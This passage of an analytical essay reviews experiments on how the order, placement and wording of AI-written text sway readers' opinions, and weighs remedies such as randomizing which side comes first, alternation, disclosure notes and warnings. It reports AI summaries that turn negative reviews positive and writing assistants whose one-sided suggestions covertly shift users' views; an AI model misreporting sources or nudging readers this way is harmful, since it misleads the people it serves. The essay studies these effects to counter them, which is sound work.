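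Order within a single source seems to matter less often. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries by four older models focused too heavily on the beginning of a text in 5.94% of cases and changed its sentiment in 21.86%. The first figure may be too high because the researchers did not rearrange the texts, and when a reviewer puts the main point first, a good summary will resemble the opening.

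### Items in a list

A user may also set the order directly by listing the points an answer should cover. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models* (EMNLP, 2025), Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues asked 12 models to describe six topics, including Albert Einstein, climate change and blockchain. They ran all 720 possible orders of the list three times each.

Most models kept the topics in the order they were given. They tended to write the longest descriptions for the first and last topics, and earlier descriptions were generally easier to read. When a model left out a topic, it usually left out the last one. The pattern varied between models, and some of the smaller ones rearranged the list or dropped topics from any position.

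These topics don't compete with one another, and the models are now old, so the results may not carry over to arguments. If they do, a model asked "Should voting be compulsory or voluntary?" will probably give the case for compulsory voting first, and swapping the two words will probably reverse the order. If a user lists six arguments, the model might cover the middle ones in less detail and leave out the last. Schilcher and colleagues did not test whether asking a model to treat every item equally would prevent this.

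## What the presentation of AI text does to readers

What an AI system puts first or emphasizes matters only if it affects readers. Researchers have begun to test whether it does, but few experiments use anything like a balanced answer. The closest used AI-written debates that presented both sides. Others moved a one-sided text up or down a page, or reworded an account that gave only one version of events.

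### Who speaks first in a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one debate, written by AI models, about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants had not read the story, so they knew only what the two sides told them. They then chose a suspect and earned a $0.50 bonus if they chose correctly.

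The sides took turns and gave three speeches each. They first described the case using facts that suited them, then accused their suspect, then replied to each other. Participants had to read the speeches in order and spend a minimum time on each, so nobody could stop after the first side, whereas people reading search results often do.

When the side accusing the culprit spoke first, 63% of participants chose correctly, compared with 41% when it spoke second, so *D* is 22 percentage points. In the second case, the other 59% chose the first speaker's suspect. Averaged over both orders, participants therefore sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time. This order effect is far larger than the usual one on a ballot, and it appeared even though the second speaker had the last word.

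Unfortunately, the debates covered only four stories, and each story had a fixed order. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and always spoke second in the other two. The 22 points are therefore a difference between two pairs of stories, and one pair may simply have been easier to solve. Two quite different explanations produce the same results:

| Explanation | Culprit's accuser first (two stories) | Culprit's accuser second (two stories) |
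| --- | --- | --- |
| All stories are equally hard, and speaking first helps | 52% + 11 = 63% | 52% − 11 = 41% |
| Order makes no difference, and the stories differ | Easier stories: 63% | Harder stories: 41% |

This is confounding, where two possible causes vary together and we cannot separate their effects. The stories probably differed in difficulty. Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most, and some false suspects are more convincing than others.

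Liu and colleagues report *p* < .001 for the difference, so a gap this large would rarely arise from chance differences between participants. But that calculation does not account for chance differences between stories. Two of the four stories have the culprit's accuser first, and there are six ways to choose those two. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would both fall in that pair one time in six, no matter how many participants were recruited.

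Liu and colleagues balanced the order of the speeches across the stories to keep it from distorting their main comparison, and reported the order difference as an additional finding. To measure an order effect, they would need to run every story in both orders. The opening speeches could swap places, but the models would have to write new replies.

Even then, the result would apply only partly to a balanced answer. A detective story has a correct solution, and good evidence for it should limit how much order sways people. A question like compulsory voting has no such solution, so the order effect might be larger. But it might also be smaller, because many people already have an opinion about voting and nobody starts with one about a fictional crime.

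### Higher or lower on the page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary at the top, some in the middle, and some had none, with placement assigned at random. Each summary was one-sided and emphasized either benefits or harms.

When the summary was at the top, attitudes moved slightly further toward its side. Placement accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes that other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.004). Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or on which policies they supported.

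The effect was clearer for summaries about harms (*d* = 0.17) than for those about benefits (*d* = 0.10, which could be chance). However, the two effects did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives little reason to think that placement matters more for harms.

Placement explained only 0.4% of the variation in attitudes, but most of that variation comes from differences between people that no summary could remove. Comparing placement with the effect of having a summary at all is more informative. A summary shifted attitudes by an average of 0.39 points on the study's scale, and moving it from the middle to the top added 0.20. If equal numbers of people saw each placement, the shift was about 0.29 points in the middle and 0.49 at the top, so a summary in the middle had about 60% of the effect of one at the top.

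Xu and colleagues had predicted this because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. But some people may have skipped the summary in the middle, or assumed that a search engine puts its most reliable material at the top. Readers are less likely to skip part of a balanced 114-word answer than part of a full page of search results.

People who stop reading a balanced answer early may see only one side, so experiments with one-sided texts can suggest how much order could affect them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who read about benefits and people who read about harms ended up about *d* = 0.52 apart. If 20% of a balanced answer's readers stopped after the first paragraph and order did not affect the other readers, the standardized difference between the two orders would be about 0.2 × 0.52, or 0.10.

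That gap may be larger on unfamiliar topics. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested AI search answers for and against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The slant of the answers strongly affected attitudes, but less so among people who had already come across the system. Xu and colleagues similarly found that summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue.

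The two experiments had conflicting results on trust in AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries about benefits influenced participants' attitudes more if the participants trusted AI, but in the ranked-choice experiment, people who trusted AI were less susceptible to slanted answers. It is therefore premature to assume that distrust of AI protects readers.

The way an answer's sources are displayed can also affect readers. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, gave 394 people one of four designs for showing an AI search system's sources: a collapsible list, cards that appear under the cursor, a list at the bottom, or a sidebar next to the text. Only the sidebar increased how much people's agreement changed. People rarely clicked on the sources in any design, so the change probably did not come from reading them. A sidebar may just make an answer look better supported.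 If a balanced answer had more sources beside one side's paragraph than the other's, the layout could favour that side even if the paragraphs were equally persuasive.

### A search page and a podcast

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, varied the order of two presentations rather than the order of two sides. They gave 483 Americans a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, such as whether obesity is a disease or whether abortion should be legal. About half started with the search page and half with the podcast. Each person's two presentations both supported a statement about the topic, both opposed it, or were both neutral. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from −3 to +3 before, between and after the two presentations.

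Wang and colleagues' analysis does not support their claim that people who started with the search page changed their attitudes less (*d* = −0.10). The coefficient behind the claim is the difference between the two groups' attitudes *before* either group had seen anything. The sequence cannot have caused that difference, which is presumably an accident of random assignment. The parts of the model that measure change showed no significant effect of sequence. Nearly the same share of each group finished with the attitude they had started with (41.6% of the podcast-first group and 41.2% of the search-first group).

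The analysis could also have missed a real effect. If starting with the podcast makes people respond more strongly to whatever they hear, supporting content will move them further up the scale and opposing content will move them further down, and the two movements will largely cancel out in the average. Comparing each slant with neutral content avoids this problem. The table gives these differences in points on the scale, and the last column adds the two stages.

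| Sequence | Content | Change after first presentation | Change after second presentation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Podcast first | Supporting | +0.64 | −0.28 | +0.36 |
| Podcast first | Opposing | −0.44 | −0.17 | −0.61 |
| Search page first | Supporting | −0.16 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Search page first | Opposing | +0.35 | −0.51 | −0.16 |

The podcast moved people toward its own side in all four comparisons, whether it came first or second, but the search page did so in only one. By the end, the supporting and opposing groups were almost 1 point apart if they started with the podcast, but less than 0.2 points apart if they started with the search page.

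This suggests that podcasts persuade people more than lists of results do, especially when the podcasts come first. The evidence is limited, because each row represents about 80 people and only two of the eight changes (+0.64 and −0.51) differ significantly from zero. An earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues compared search pages with AI podcasts and found no significant difference in attitude change.

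### Summaries that change the tone

The largest effect in this research comes from wording. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) shows that AI summaries often change the sentiment of a text. The researchers at first compared only the texts, but they added an experiment with readers after a peer reviewer objected that they had not tested whether these changes affect anyone's decisions.

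According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after an original review. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that people were willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

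Customers were 32 percentage points more likely to buy after reading a summary than after reading the original reviews, a relative increase of about 62%. The university's announcement incorrectly describes this as 32% more likely. The result does not apply to AI summaries in general, because the researchers chose cases in which the summary had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

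In the earlier version of the paper, each of four models turned a neutral or negative Amazon review positive only about 4% of the time. If those summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the others have no effect, the average increase is only 1.3 points. Ordinary summaries from these models might even lead shoppers to buy less, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth.

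The small sample also makes the size of the effect uncertain. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which implies roughly 660 purchase decisions, or nine or ten per person. A standard chi-squared test treats those decisions as independent, but some people are more willing to buy than others. If we cautiously count one decision per person and assume two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 53 points. The effect on these products was probably real, but it could have been much smaller or larger than 32 points.

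The effect is also not purely one of framing, because a summary that makes a negative review sound positive misreports it, and a reader who then wants the product is responding sensibly to bad information. The summaries differed from the reviews in length and style as well, so a third group that read accurate AI summaries of the same reviews would have shown how much of the effect came from the change in sentiment.

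A balanced answer could misreport one side in the same way. Opponents of compulsory voting may argue that it violates a basic right. If a model writes that they "have some concerns about individual choice", the answer includes their argument but makes it much milder.

### Two events in American history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested factually accurate accounts that differed in framing. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The participants then answered questions about related issues today, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

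Each participant read summaries from one of four sources: Wikipedia, GPT-4o by default, GPT-4o instructed to take a liberal perspective, or GPT-4o instructed to take a conservative perspective. The opinion scale runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
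| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives.

The default version matters most here because it is closest to what a user gets from a simple question, but the evidence for its effect is the weakest. Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately and found no significant effect of the default version in any group. A further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the liberal version's effect was large enough to detect in all three.

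The comparison with Wikipedia also cannot show which text was slanted. Readers of GPT-4o's default text ended up slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, but this could happen if GPT-4o's text leaned left or if Wikipedia's leaned right. The texts may also have included different facts, so the effect may not come from framing alone.

Shu and colleagues chose these two events because few people know much about them. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell calls the effects modest and thinks well-known events, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced none. Karell also suggests that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, though nobody has tested this yet.

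Each participant read only one account of each event, so the results are most relevant to the wording that both sides of a balanced answer share, such as an introduction on the history of compulsory voting.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that swaps the order of the two sides in a single balanced chatbot answer and measures readers' opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) is partly relevant because it compared a balanced chatbot with one that always opposed the participant's view and one that always reinforced it. Of the 83 participants, 31% changed their opinion after talking to the balanced chatbot, compared with 59% for the opposing one and 33% for the reinforcing one.

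The balanced chatbot changed the minds of only nine of its 29 users, significantly fewer than the opposing chatbot did. These figures do not show whether the changes favoured one side, or how many people would have changed their answer without talking to a chatbot. The experiment did not vary the order of the arguments.

An experiment to fill the gap could be fairly simple. Researchers would ask a current model for balanced answers to 40 contested questions, with one paragraph per side. They would edit the paragraphs so that neither refers to the other and either can come first. Each participant would see several questions. For each question, researchers would randomly assign them to read side A first, side B first, or no answer. Participants would then choose a side and rate how strongly they favour it.

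Every question would appear in both orders, which avoids the confound in the debate study. The people who read no answer would be the control group.

Detecting a *D* of 4 points with 80% probability would take about 2,450 answers in each order, if the effect is the same for every question. With a third group of the same size and five questions per person, researchers would need about 1,500 participants, fewer than either Xu and colleagues or Shu and colleagues recruited.

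The precision of the average *D* depends on the number of questions as well as the number of people. If *D* varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval around the average would be about ±3.2 points with 40 questions. With the same number of answers spread over four questions, it would be about ±5.6 points, too wide to distinguish an average effect of 4 points from zero.

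The researchers should not ask for an opinion between the two paragraphs, because Burns and colleagues found that this weakens the first argument's influence. They should ask again a week later, since Miller and Campbell found primacy only after a delay. They should also record how long each paragraph stays on the screen, to separate people who read both sides from people who stopped after the first.

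Asking each participant several questions also means the researchers could compare each person's answers and identify any people who consistently follow the first side and any who consistently follow the last, even if the two groups cancel out in *D*.

Paid participants would still be reading about questions they had not asked. Someone who asks an AI system about assisted dying because a parent is ill will probably read the answer more carefully than they would, and may respond differently to its order. Researchers could test this by letting people bring their own questions, having the model write both paragraphs, and randomizing only which one appears first.

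## What randomizing the order repairs, and what other remedies add

An AI company could permanently randomize which side goes first in each balanced answer. This would remove the slant that order adds to the answers' combined effect on the public, but not the slant from other sources.

### What the coin does to the average

Suppose a system opens a share *q* of its answers to a question with side A. That share of readers favours A at the rate *p*(AB), and the rest favour A at the rate *p*(BA). Average support for A is therefore

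*q* × *p*(AB) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(BA) = [*p*(AB) + *p*(BA)]/2 + (*q* − 1/2) × *D*

The first term on the right is the midpoint between the two orders. The second is the slant due to order, which depends on how unevenly the two sides share the opening position and how strongly readers respond to order. A fair coin sets *q* to 1/2, so the slant is zero whatever the value of *D*, and the company doesn't need to know whether its readers show primacy or recency.

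The middle column of the table uses invented values of 54% for *p*(AB) and 46% for *p*(BA), so *D* is 8 points. In the last column, side B's case is more vivid, which lowers support for A by 6 points in both orders.

| Share of answers that open with A | Average support for A, equally vivid | Average support for A, B more vivid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 54% | 48% |
| 62.5% | 51% | 45% |
| 50% (fair coin) | 50% | 44% |
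| 0% | 46% | 40% |

The second row uses 62.5% because that is how often the models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study opened with the libertarian side on social topics. Choosing the order by coin flip instead changes average support by only 1 percentage point here, but that is 10,000 people in every million readers.

In the last column, the coin flip removes the order slant but leaves the 6-point slant from vividness. Support reaches only 48% even when the system always opens with A, so no choice of order can bring it back to 50%, and someone has to edit the text. Editing is also needed to fix a loaded heading or evidence that the answer gives for only one side.

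Opening with each side equally often is not enough unless the order is also unrelated to who is reading. Suppose half of readers are attentive, with a *D* of +8, and half are inattentive, with a *D* of −8. If attentive readers always get A first and inattentive readers always get B first, each side opens half the answers, but 54% of each group favours A. Something like this could happen if a model chooses the order based on the question's wording, because different kinds of people word their questions differently, but not if the order is chosen by coin flip.

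### What it leaves for each reader

Every reader still sees only one order. *D* is a net figure, so when it is 8 points, at least 8% of readers would have answered differently if they had seen the other order. The true share could be much larger. If 54% followed whichever side came first and 46% followed whichever came last, nobody's answer would depend on the arguments, but *p*(AB) and *p*(BA) would be the same as in the example.

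In the mildest case, where 8% of readers follow the first side and nobody follows the last, randomizing the order leads 4% of all readers to side A and 4% to side B. The two groups cancel out in a poll or a referendum, but a person using the answer to decide about an operation can still be swayed by the order they happened to see.

Experiments and elections both show that balancing the order evens out its effect on average but doesn't remove it in individual cases. Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order across their debates, but participants still chose the culprit 63% or 41% of the time, depending on the order they saw. Among the 72 people whose debates included no deliberate attempt to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, although differences between the stories may explain part of both gaps. In the Ohio counties that Miller and Krosnick studied, rotating the names on the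 ballot spread the advantage of being listed first among the candidates, but order still had a reliable effect on votes in 48% of the races.

### Rotation and lotteries

Election officials have two main ways to share out that advantage. They can draw one order by lottery and print it on every ballot, or rotate the order from one district to the next. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for American officials, illustrates rotation with five candidates for governor, each listed first in some districts.

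A lottery for ballot order is fair only before the draw takes place. With the invented values above, each of two candidates has an even chance of winning the draw, but the winner then gets 54% of the vote and the loser 46%. Rotating the order across districts gives each candidate about 50% in the same election, provided that the districts are similar in size and politics.

A random draw can also be unfair if it gives some candidates a better chance of being listed first. North Carolina draws a letter and lists the candidates alphabetically from there. Among the guide's five sample candidates (Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams), Tawa would come first after any letter from M to T, a chance of 8 in 26 (31%). Williams would come first only after U, V or W, a chance of 3 in 26 (12%). The state also decides at random whether to reverse the alphabet, which brings each candidate's chance to between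 17% and 25%.

An AI company could toss one coin for each question and store the result. All users would then get the same order, and the answer on compulsory voting would permanently favour whichever side won the toss. If the company instead tossed a coin for each answer, the result would be closer to rotation. Over a million answers, the share that opens with side A would almost certainly be between 49.9% and 50.1%.

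The Center for Civic Design recommends lottery-ball machines over computers because, it says, a program is not transparent and won't give the same result twice. But a program can repeat its results if it generates its random numbers from a fixed starting value, called a seed. A company could calculate each order from a seed and the conversation's number, and let auditors repeat the calculation. It should use ordinary software for this, since a language model asked to pick a side "at random" may pick one more often.

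### Habits that survive a shuffle

Ballots on which voters rank the candidates show another limit of randomizing. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) distinguishes position effects, in which a candidate gains from a particular place on the ballot, from "pattern ranking", in which a voter fills in a shape without regard to the names. A typical American ballot of this kind has a row for each candidate and a column for each rank, so the shape might be a zigzag or a diagonal line. The simplest pattern is the donkey vote, a straight diagonal.

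Atsusaka showed 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska the real candidates in their 2022 elections, in fully randomized order. Of 264 tests for position effects, 240 (91%) were not significant. This is weak evidence that position doesn't matter, because 200 of the tests concerned Oakland's ten candidates, and only about 26 people saw each of those candidates in any given position.

The evidence for pattern ranking is stronger. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, and each ranking makes a different shape on the ballot. If the candidates are listed in random order and everyone ranks by preference, each shape should appear on about 4% of ballots, however popular the candidates are. In the Alaskan survey, some shapes appeared far more often than others, especially the straight diagonal. People also ranked the same candidates twice, usually with the names listed in a different order each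 time. In one race 31% of them made the same shape both times, and in the other 37% did, although no more than 3% had seen the same order twice.

Atsusaka then looked for donkey votes in Alaska's 2022 Senate election. The state lists candidates alphabetically in its first district and rotates the names through the other 39. Among voters who ranked all four candidates, each top-to-bottom ranking was 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points more common in the districts where it matched the ballot. If the extra rankings were all donkey votes, the four differences should be about equal, but the largest were for the rankings that began with Lisa Murkowski and Kelly Tshibaka, the two leading candidates. Perhaps some voters sincerely put one of them first and filled in the rest in ballot order.

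Ballot design can therefore influence how people rank candidates even when the order is fully random, and Atsusaka warns that this may also affect who wins. A changed winner is more likely with rotation than with a full shuffle. A full shuffle spreads the patterned votes evenly over all possible rankings, which narrows every lead but favours nobody, so it should change a result only by chance in a very close race. Rotation keeps each candidate next to the same neighbours. If A, B, C and D always appear in that order and officials eliminate B first, every donkey vote for B passes to C. A company that wants to vary the order of the arguments within each side should therefore shuffle them, because rotation would nearly always put the same argument straight after the strongest one.

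### What a coin toss costs in prose

Unlike candidates' names, paragraphs may not make sense in every order. The supporters' case for a policy often explains what the policy is, so readers who see the opponents' case first may not understand what the opponents are objecting to. The writer can move the explanation into an introduction, but if its wording is slanted, randomizing the order of the two cases cannot cancel the slant, because every reader sees the same introduction.

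Rebuttals are a bigger problem. Suppose the side that comes last always replies to the other, and a reply by A raises support for A by 2 points while a reply by B lowers it by 6. With the values above, support for A is 54 − 6 = 48% when B comes last and 46 + 2 = 48% when A does. An experimenter who compared the two orders would find no order effect, but support for A is 2 points too low in both.

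A 1962 mock-trial experiment by Chester Insko suggests that replies can matter more than position. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) recounts that Insko varied whether each side's statement discussed the other side's evidence. The second side had the advantage when it alone discussed the opposing evidence. When jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute, the first side had the advantage if it alone did so. A writer can leave out replies or let both sides reply, but adding replies makes the text longer.

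Order can also change which side readers think bears the burden of proof. In experiments reported in *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (1996), people read a dispute between two speakers and judged which had the greater burden. Making the first claim increased a speaker's burden, and issuing the final challenge, such as asking for evidence, sometimes reduced it. If an answer about compulsory voting opens with the opponents, readers may therefore expect them to justify opposing it, whereas the usual order leads readers to expect supporters to justify the change.

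Users may also notice that the order varies. Two people who ask the same question will get opposite orders half the time, and so will one person who asks twice. This could look like inconsistency or a change of mind. A system that stores the first answer could deliberately reverse the order the second time and explain why.

In a longer conversation, the first toss affects what comes later. A user who replies "tell me more about the first argument" will get more of whichever side won the toss. This still evens out over many users, but individual conversations differ more from one another than single answers would. A new toss for each turn reduces these differences but still allows long runs, since three tosses in a row favour the same side one time in four. Alternating after a random start avoids such runs, unless the user's question determines which side the answer must cover.

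### Mixing the two sides

The coin changes *q*. Other remedies try to reduce *D* itself, so that the order matters less to each reader.

Showing everyone both orders can reduce the order effect but not remove it, because the two versions must also come in some order. Someone who reads A, B and then B, A has read A both first and last. In the worked example of the belief-adjustment model, readers with half sensitivity ended up 0.09 apart depending on which order they read. If each reader then sees the other order too, the gap shrinks to about 0.05 and changes direction. Readers would have to read twice as much text to roughly halve the effect, and many would skip the repeat.

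Alternating between the sides doesn't make a text longer, and Engel and colleagues tested it directly. In their second experiment, 332 people judged whether an employee had stolen money from a company's safe. They could not go back to a piece of evidence after seeing it. Half also had to say midway which verdict they were leaning toward. The table shows the share who convicted, calculated from the published regression.

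| Order of the evidence | Not asked midway | Asked midway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incriminating first | 28% | 33% |
| Alternating | 41% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 55% | 58% |

The evidence presented last had a large advantage. Choosing between the two block orders by coin toss would produce an average conviction rate of about 42% in the first column and 45% in the second, almost exactly what alternating produced. But a defendant's chance of conviction would then depend on the toss, whereas alternating gives every defendant about the same chance.

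The result for alternating the evidence is less certain than the recency effect. In the first experiment, with 221 people, estimates of the probability of guilt differed significantly between the alternating order and the order with incriminating evidence first, but verdicts did not.

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) found that ranking bias had no effect on votes when search results alternated between two British party leaders, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. But the alternating list was the experiment's control group and came in only one version, which leaned slightly toward Cameron by the researchers' own measure (0.39, compared with 2.86 for the ranking designed to favour him). A proper test of alternation would include a second list that started with the other leader.

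Alternating between the sides can interrupt a prose argument, where one point often leads to the next, a problem that search results don't have. Petty, Tormala and colleagues also found that running the arguments together reversed the order effect instead of removing it. A table or two columns would keep each case whole while letting readers compare the sides. Nobody seems to have tested whether this layout reduces order effects on opinions about contested questions, and the left-right order would still need to be randomized.

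### Waiting until the end to judge

Another remedy is to encourage readers to withhold judgment until they have read everything. The two most relevant experiments give conflicting evidence about how much this would help. Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect only when people judged piece by piece. Engel and colleagues found an order effect of about the same size whether or not they asked people for an opinion midway (25 points when asked, 27 when not).

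The difference may come from how people received the evidence. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, the people who showed no clear order effect saw each side's whole case at once. Engel's participants saw isolated facts, so they may have revised their opinions after each one even when nobody asked them to. If so, whether readers can take in each case as a whole matters more than when they state an opinion. A balanced answer should then appear all at once, with each side in one block, rather than word by word, as chatbots usually display it. Putting each side in one block conflicts with the case for alternating, and no experiment has compared the two arrangements on a balanced answer.

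A longer wait is not obviously better, since Miller and Campbell found primacy after a week's delay.

### Telling readers that the order is random

With a short note, such as "A coin toss decided which side comes first", readers would have no reason to treat the order as a sign of which case is stronger.

Several experiments suggest that telling readers the order is random could reduce its effect. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, describes research by Jon Krosnick, Fan Li and Darrin Lehman in which people had to combine a general statistic with details of a particular case. When the two conflicted, people relied more on whichever came last. This recency effect largely disappeared when the researchers said they had chosen the order at random. *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007) found the same for arguments in a persuasive message.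 Order had no reliable effect once the researchers had discredited the idea that it indicated importance. When order did have an effect, the arguments' perceived importance accounted for it.

In one study from *Inferring the importance of arguments*, people read one argument for a position and one against. Igou explains in *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information* that the second argument had more influence, a recency effect, only when a single communicator presented both. With two communicators the effect was absent, presumably because neither had chosen the order. A chatbot's answer comes from a single source, so readers may look for meaning in its order.

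However, people may not treat a computer as a communicator. Schwarz also describes an experiment in which people read a short sketch of a man and estimated the chance that he was an engineer, knowing that 30% of his group were engineers. Their average estimate was 76% when they believed a psychologist had written the sketch, and 40% when they believed a computer had picked its sentences at random. The experiment dates from 1991, and a chatbot that replies in fluent prose probably seems more like the psychologist.

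A note telling readers that a coin flip decided the order is honest and easy to add and test. It can remove only the part of *D* that comes from reading meaning into the order. It would not change the effects of forgetting, fading attention or the contrast between the two cases.

### Labels, alerts and prompts

Epstein and colleagues also tried alerting people to biased rankings. They assigned 1,200 people to see no alert, 1,200 to see a banner naming the favoured candidate, and 1,200 to see the banner plus a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0% with no alert, 22.1% with the banner alone and 13.8% with both. If each group started evenly split, these rises correspond to a *D* of about 39, 22 and 14 points.

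The marks seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. The favoured candidate changed at the 16th result, and people who could see this spent more time on the results below it. Similar marks might therefore help most in balanced answers so long that many people stop reading halfway.

Two smaller studies support this explanation. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) found that labels showing each result's stance led 203 people to read a more varied selection, but found no evidence that explaining the labels changed opinions. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), with 257 people, labels again increased variety, especially when the ranking was biased, but only in an unplanned analysis.

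Among people in Epstein's experiment who saw no alert, those who complained of bias moved further toward the favoured candidate than the others did (67.9% compared with 36.8%). Fewer than 100 people noticed the bias, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result does not support the hope that observant readers will correct for order by themselves.

Prompts can give readers a specific way to check their own judgment. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with conflicting results. People still gave higher ratings to the study that supported their view when they were asked to be fair and unbiased, but not when they were asked whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had found the opposite. A chatbot could similarly ask, "Would you feel the same if you had read the second paragraph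 first?"

That experiment corrected for people's existing opinions, and a reader without an opinion may find the chatbot's question hard to answer. Broader training is also unreliable. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* reports mixed evidence on whether people taught about their biases apply the lessons elsewhere. It describes lateral reading, or checking a claim against other sources, as more promising. For a balanced answer, that could mean reading each side's case in its supporters' own words.

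### Why warnings often fail

A general warning is the simplest remedy to add, but it did not work in a large study of AI writing assistants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, some with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of testing. Those who had the assistant ended up with opinions almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone.

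Another group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list before writing, and the effect on them was smaller. The suggestions therefore did more than supply information. About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

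The second experiment had 1,097 participants, four topics (the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking) and a newer model. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. They warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, according to the study's abstract, published in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

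The participants wrote with an assistant whose suggestions supported only one side, rather than reading a balanced answer. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, and a warning does not change that. The study is therefore better evidence that a warning can fail than that it would fail for readers of balanced answers.

Other warnings have worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who learned its error rate followed its bad advice less often, and a general warning also helped in a second experiment. In a third, the general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them, but it made them less likely to repeat the same mistakes later on their own.

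*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a chatbot that argued for economists' consensus view. Some first read that its training data came mainly from sources on the opposite political side to their own. The chatbot was told to be truthful, so the warning may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

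Warnings seem to work better when they give people something to act on. An error rate indicates how often to distrust a system, and Epstein's marks showed which results favoured whom. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing*, which Epstein and colleagues cite, tested a general warning about misleading information. People searched for information on vaccination and got equal numbers of results for and against it, in random order. The warning did little unless clear factual information came with it.

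Readers warned about order effects would learn that their judgment might be off, but not by how much or even in which direction, since both primacy and recency occur. Some might overcorrect, as Luchins's readers did when his warnings turned primacy into recency.

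## What can be asked of an AI when no presentation is neutral

Choosing the order by coin toss still gives each reader only one order, and a writer who alternates between the sides must start with one. If every arrangement influences somebody, it may seem unreasonable to object to any one of them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give the best-known version of this argument in *The Cafeteria* (2008), the introduction to their book *Nudge*.

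Thaler and Sunstein imagine Carolyn, who runs the food services of a large school system. Just by rearranging the food, she can raise or lower the amount children take of many items by as much as 25%. She has to arrange the food somehow, and she could do it to make the children best off, put it in random order, try to match what they would choose on their own, or maximize profits.

Thaler and Sunstein favour the first option. They grant that a random order is "in one sense neutral", but object that it would leave children at some schools with less healthy diets than children at others. Matching the children's own choices is hard because what they choose depends on the order.

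An AI system that writes a balanced answer also has to put one side first. But Carolyn knows that carrots are healthier than French fries, whereas people disagree about whether compulsory voting is better than voluntary voting. A company that arranged its AI's answers to lead readers to what it considers the right conclusion would be taking a side without admitting it. The objection to random order is also weaker here, because it depends on knowing which outcome is worse.

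### Influence that the argument does not excuse

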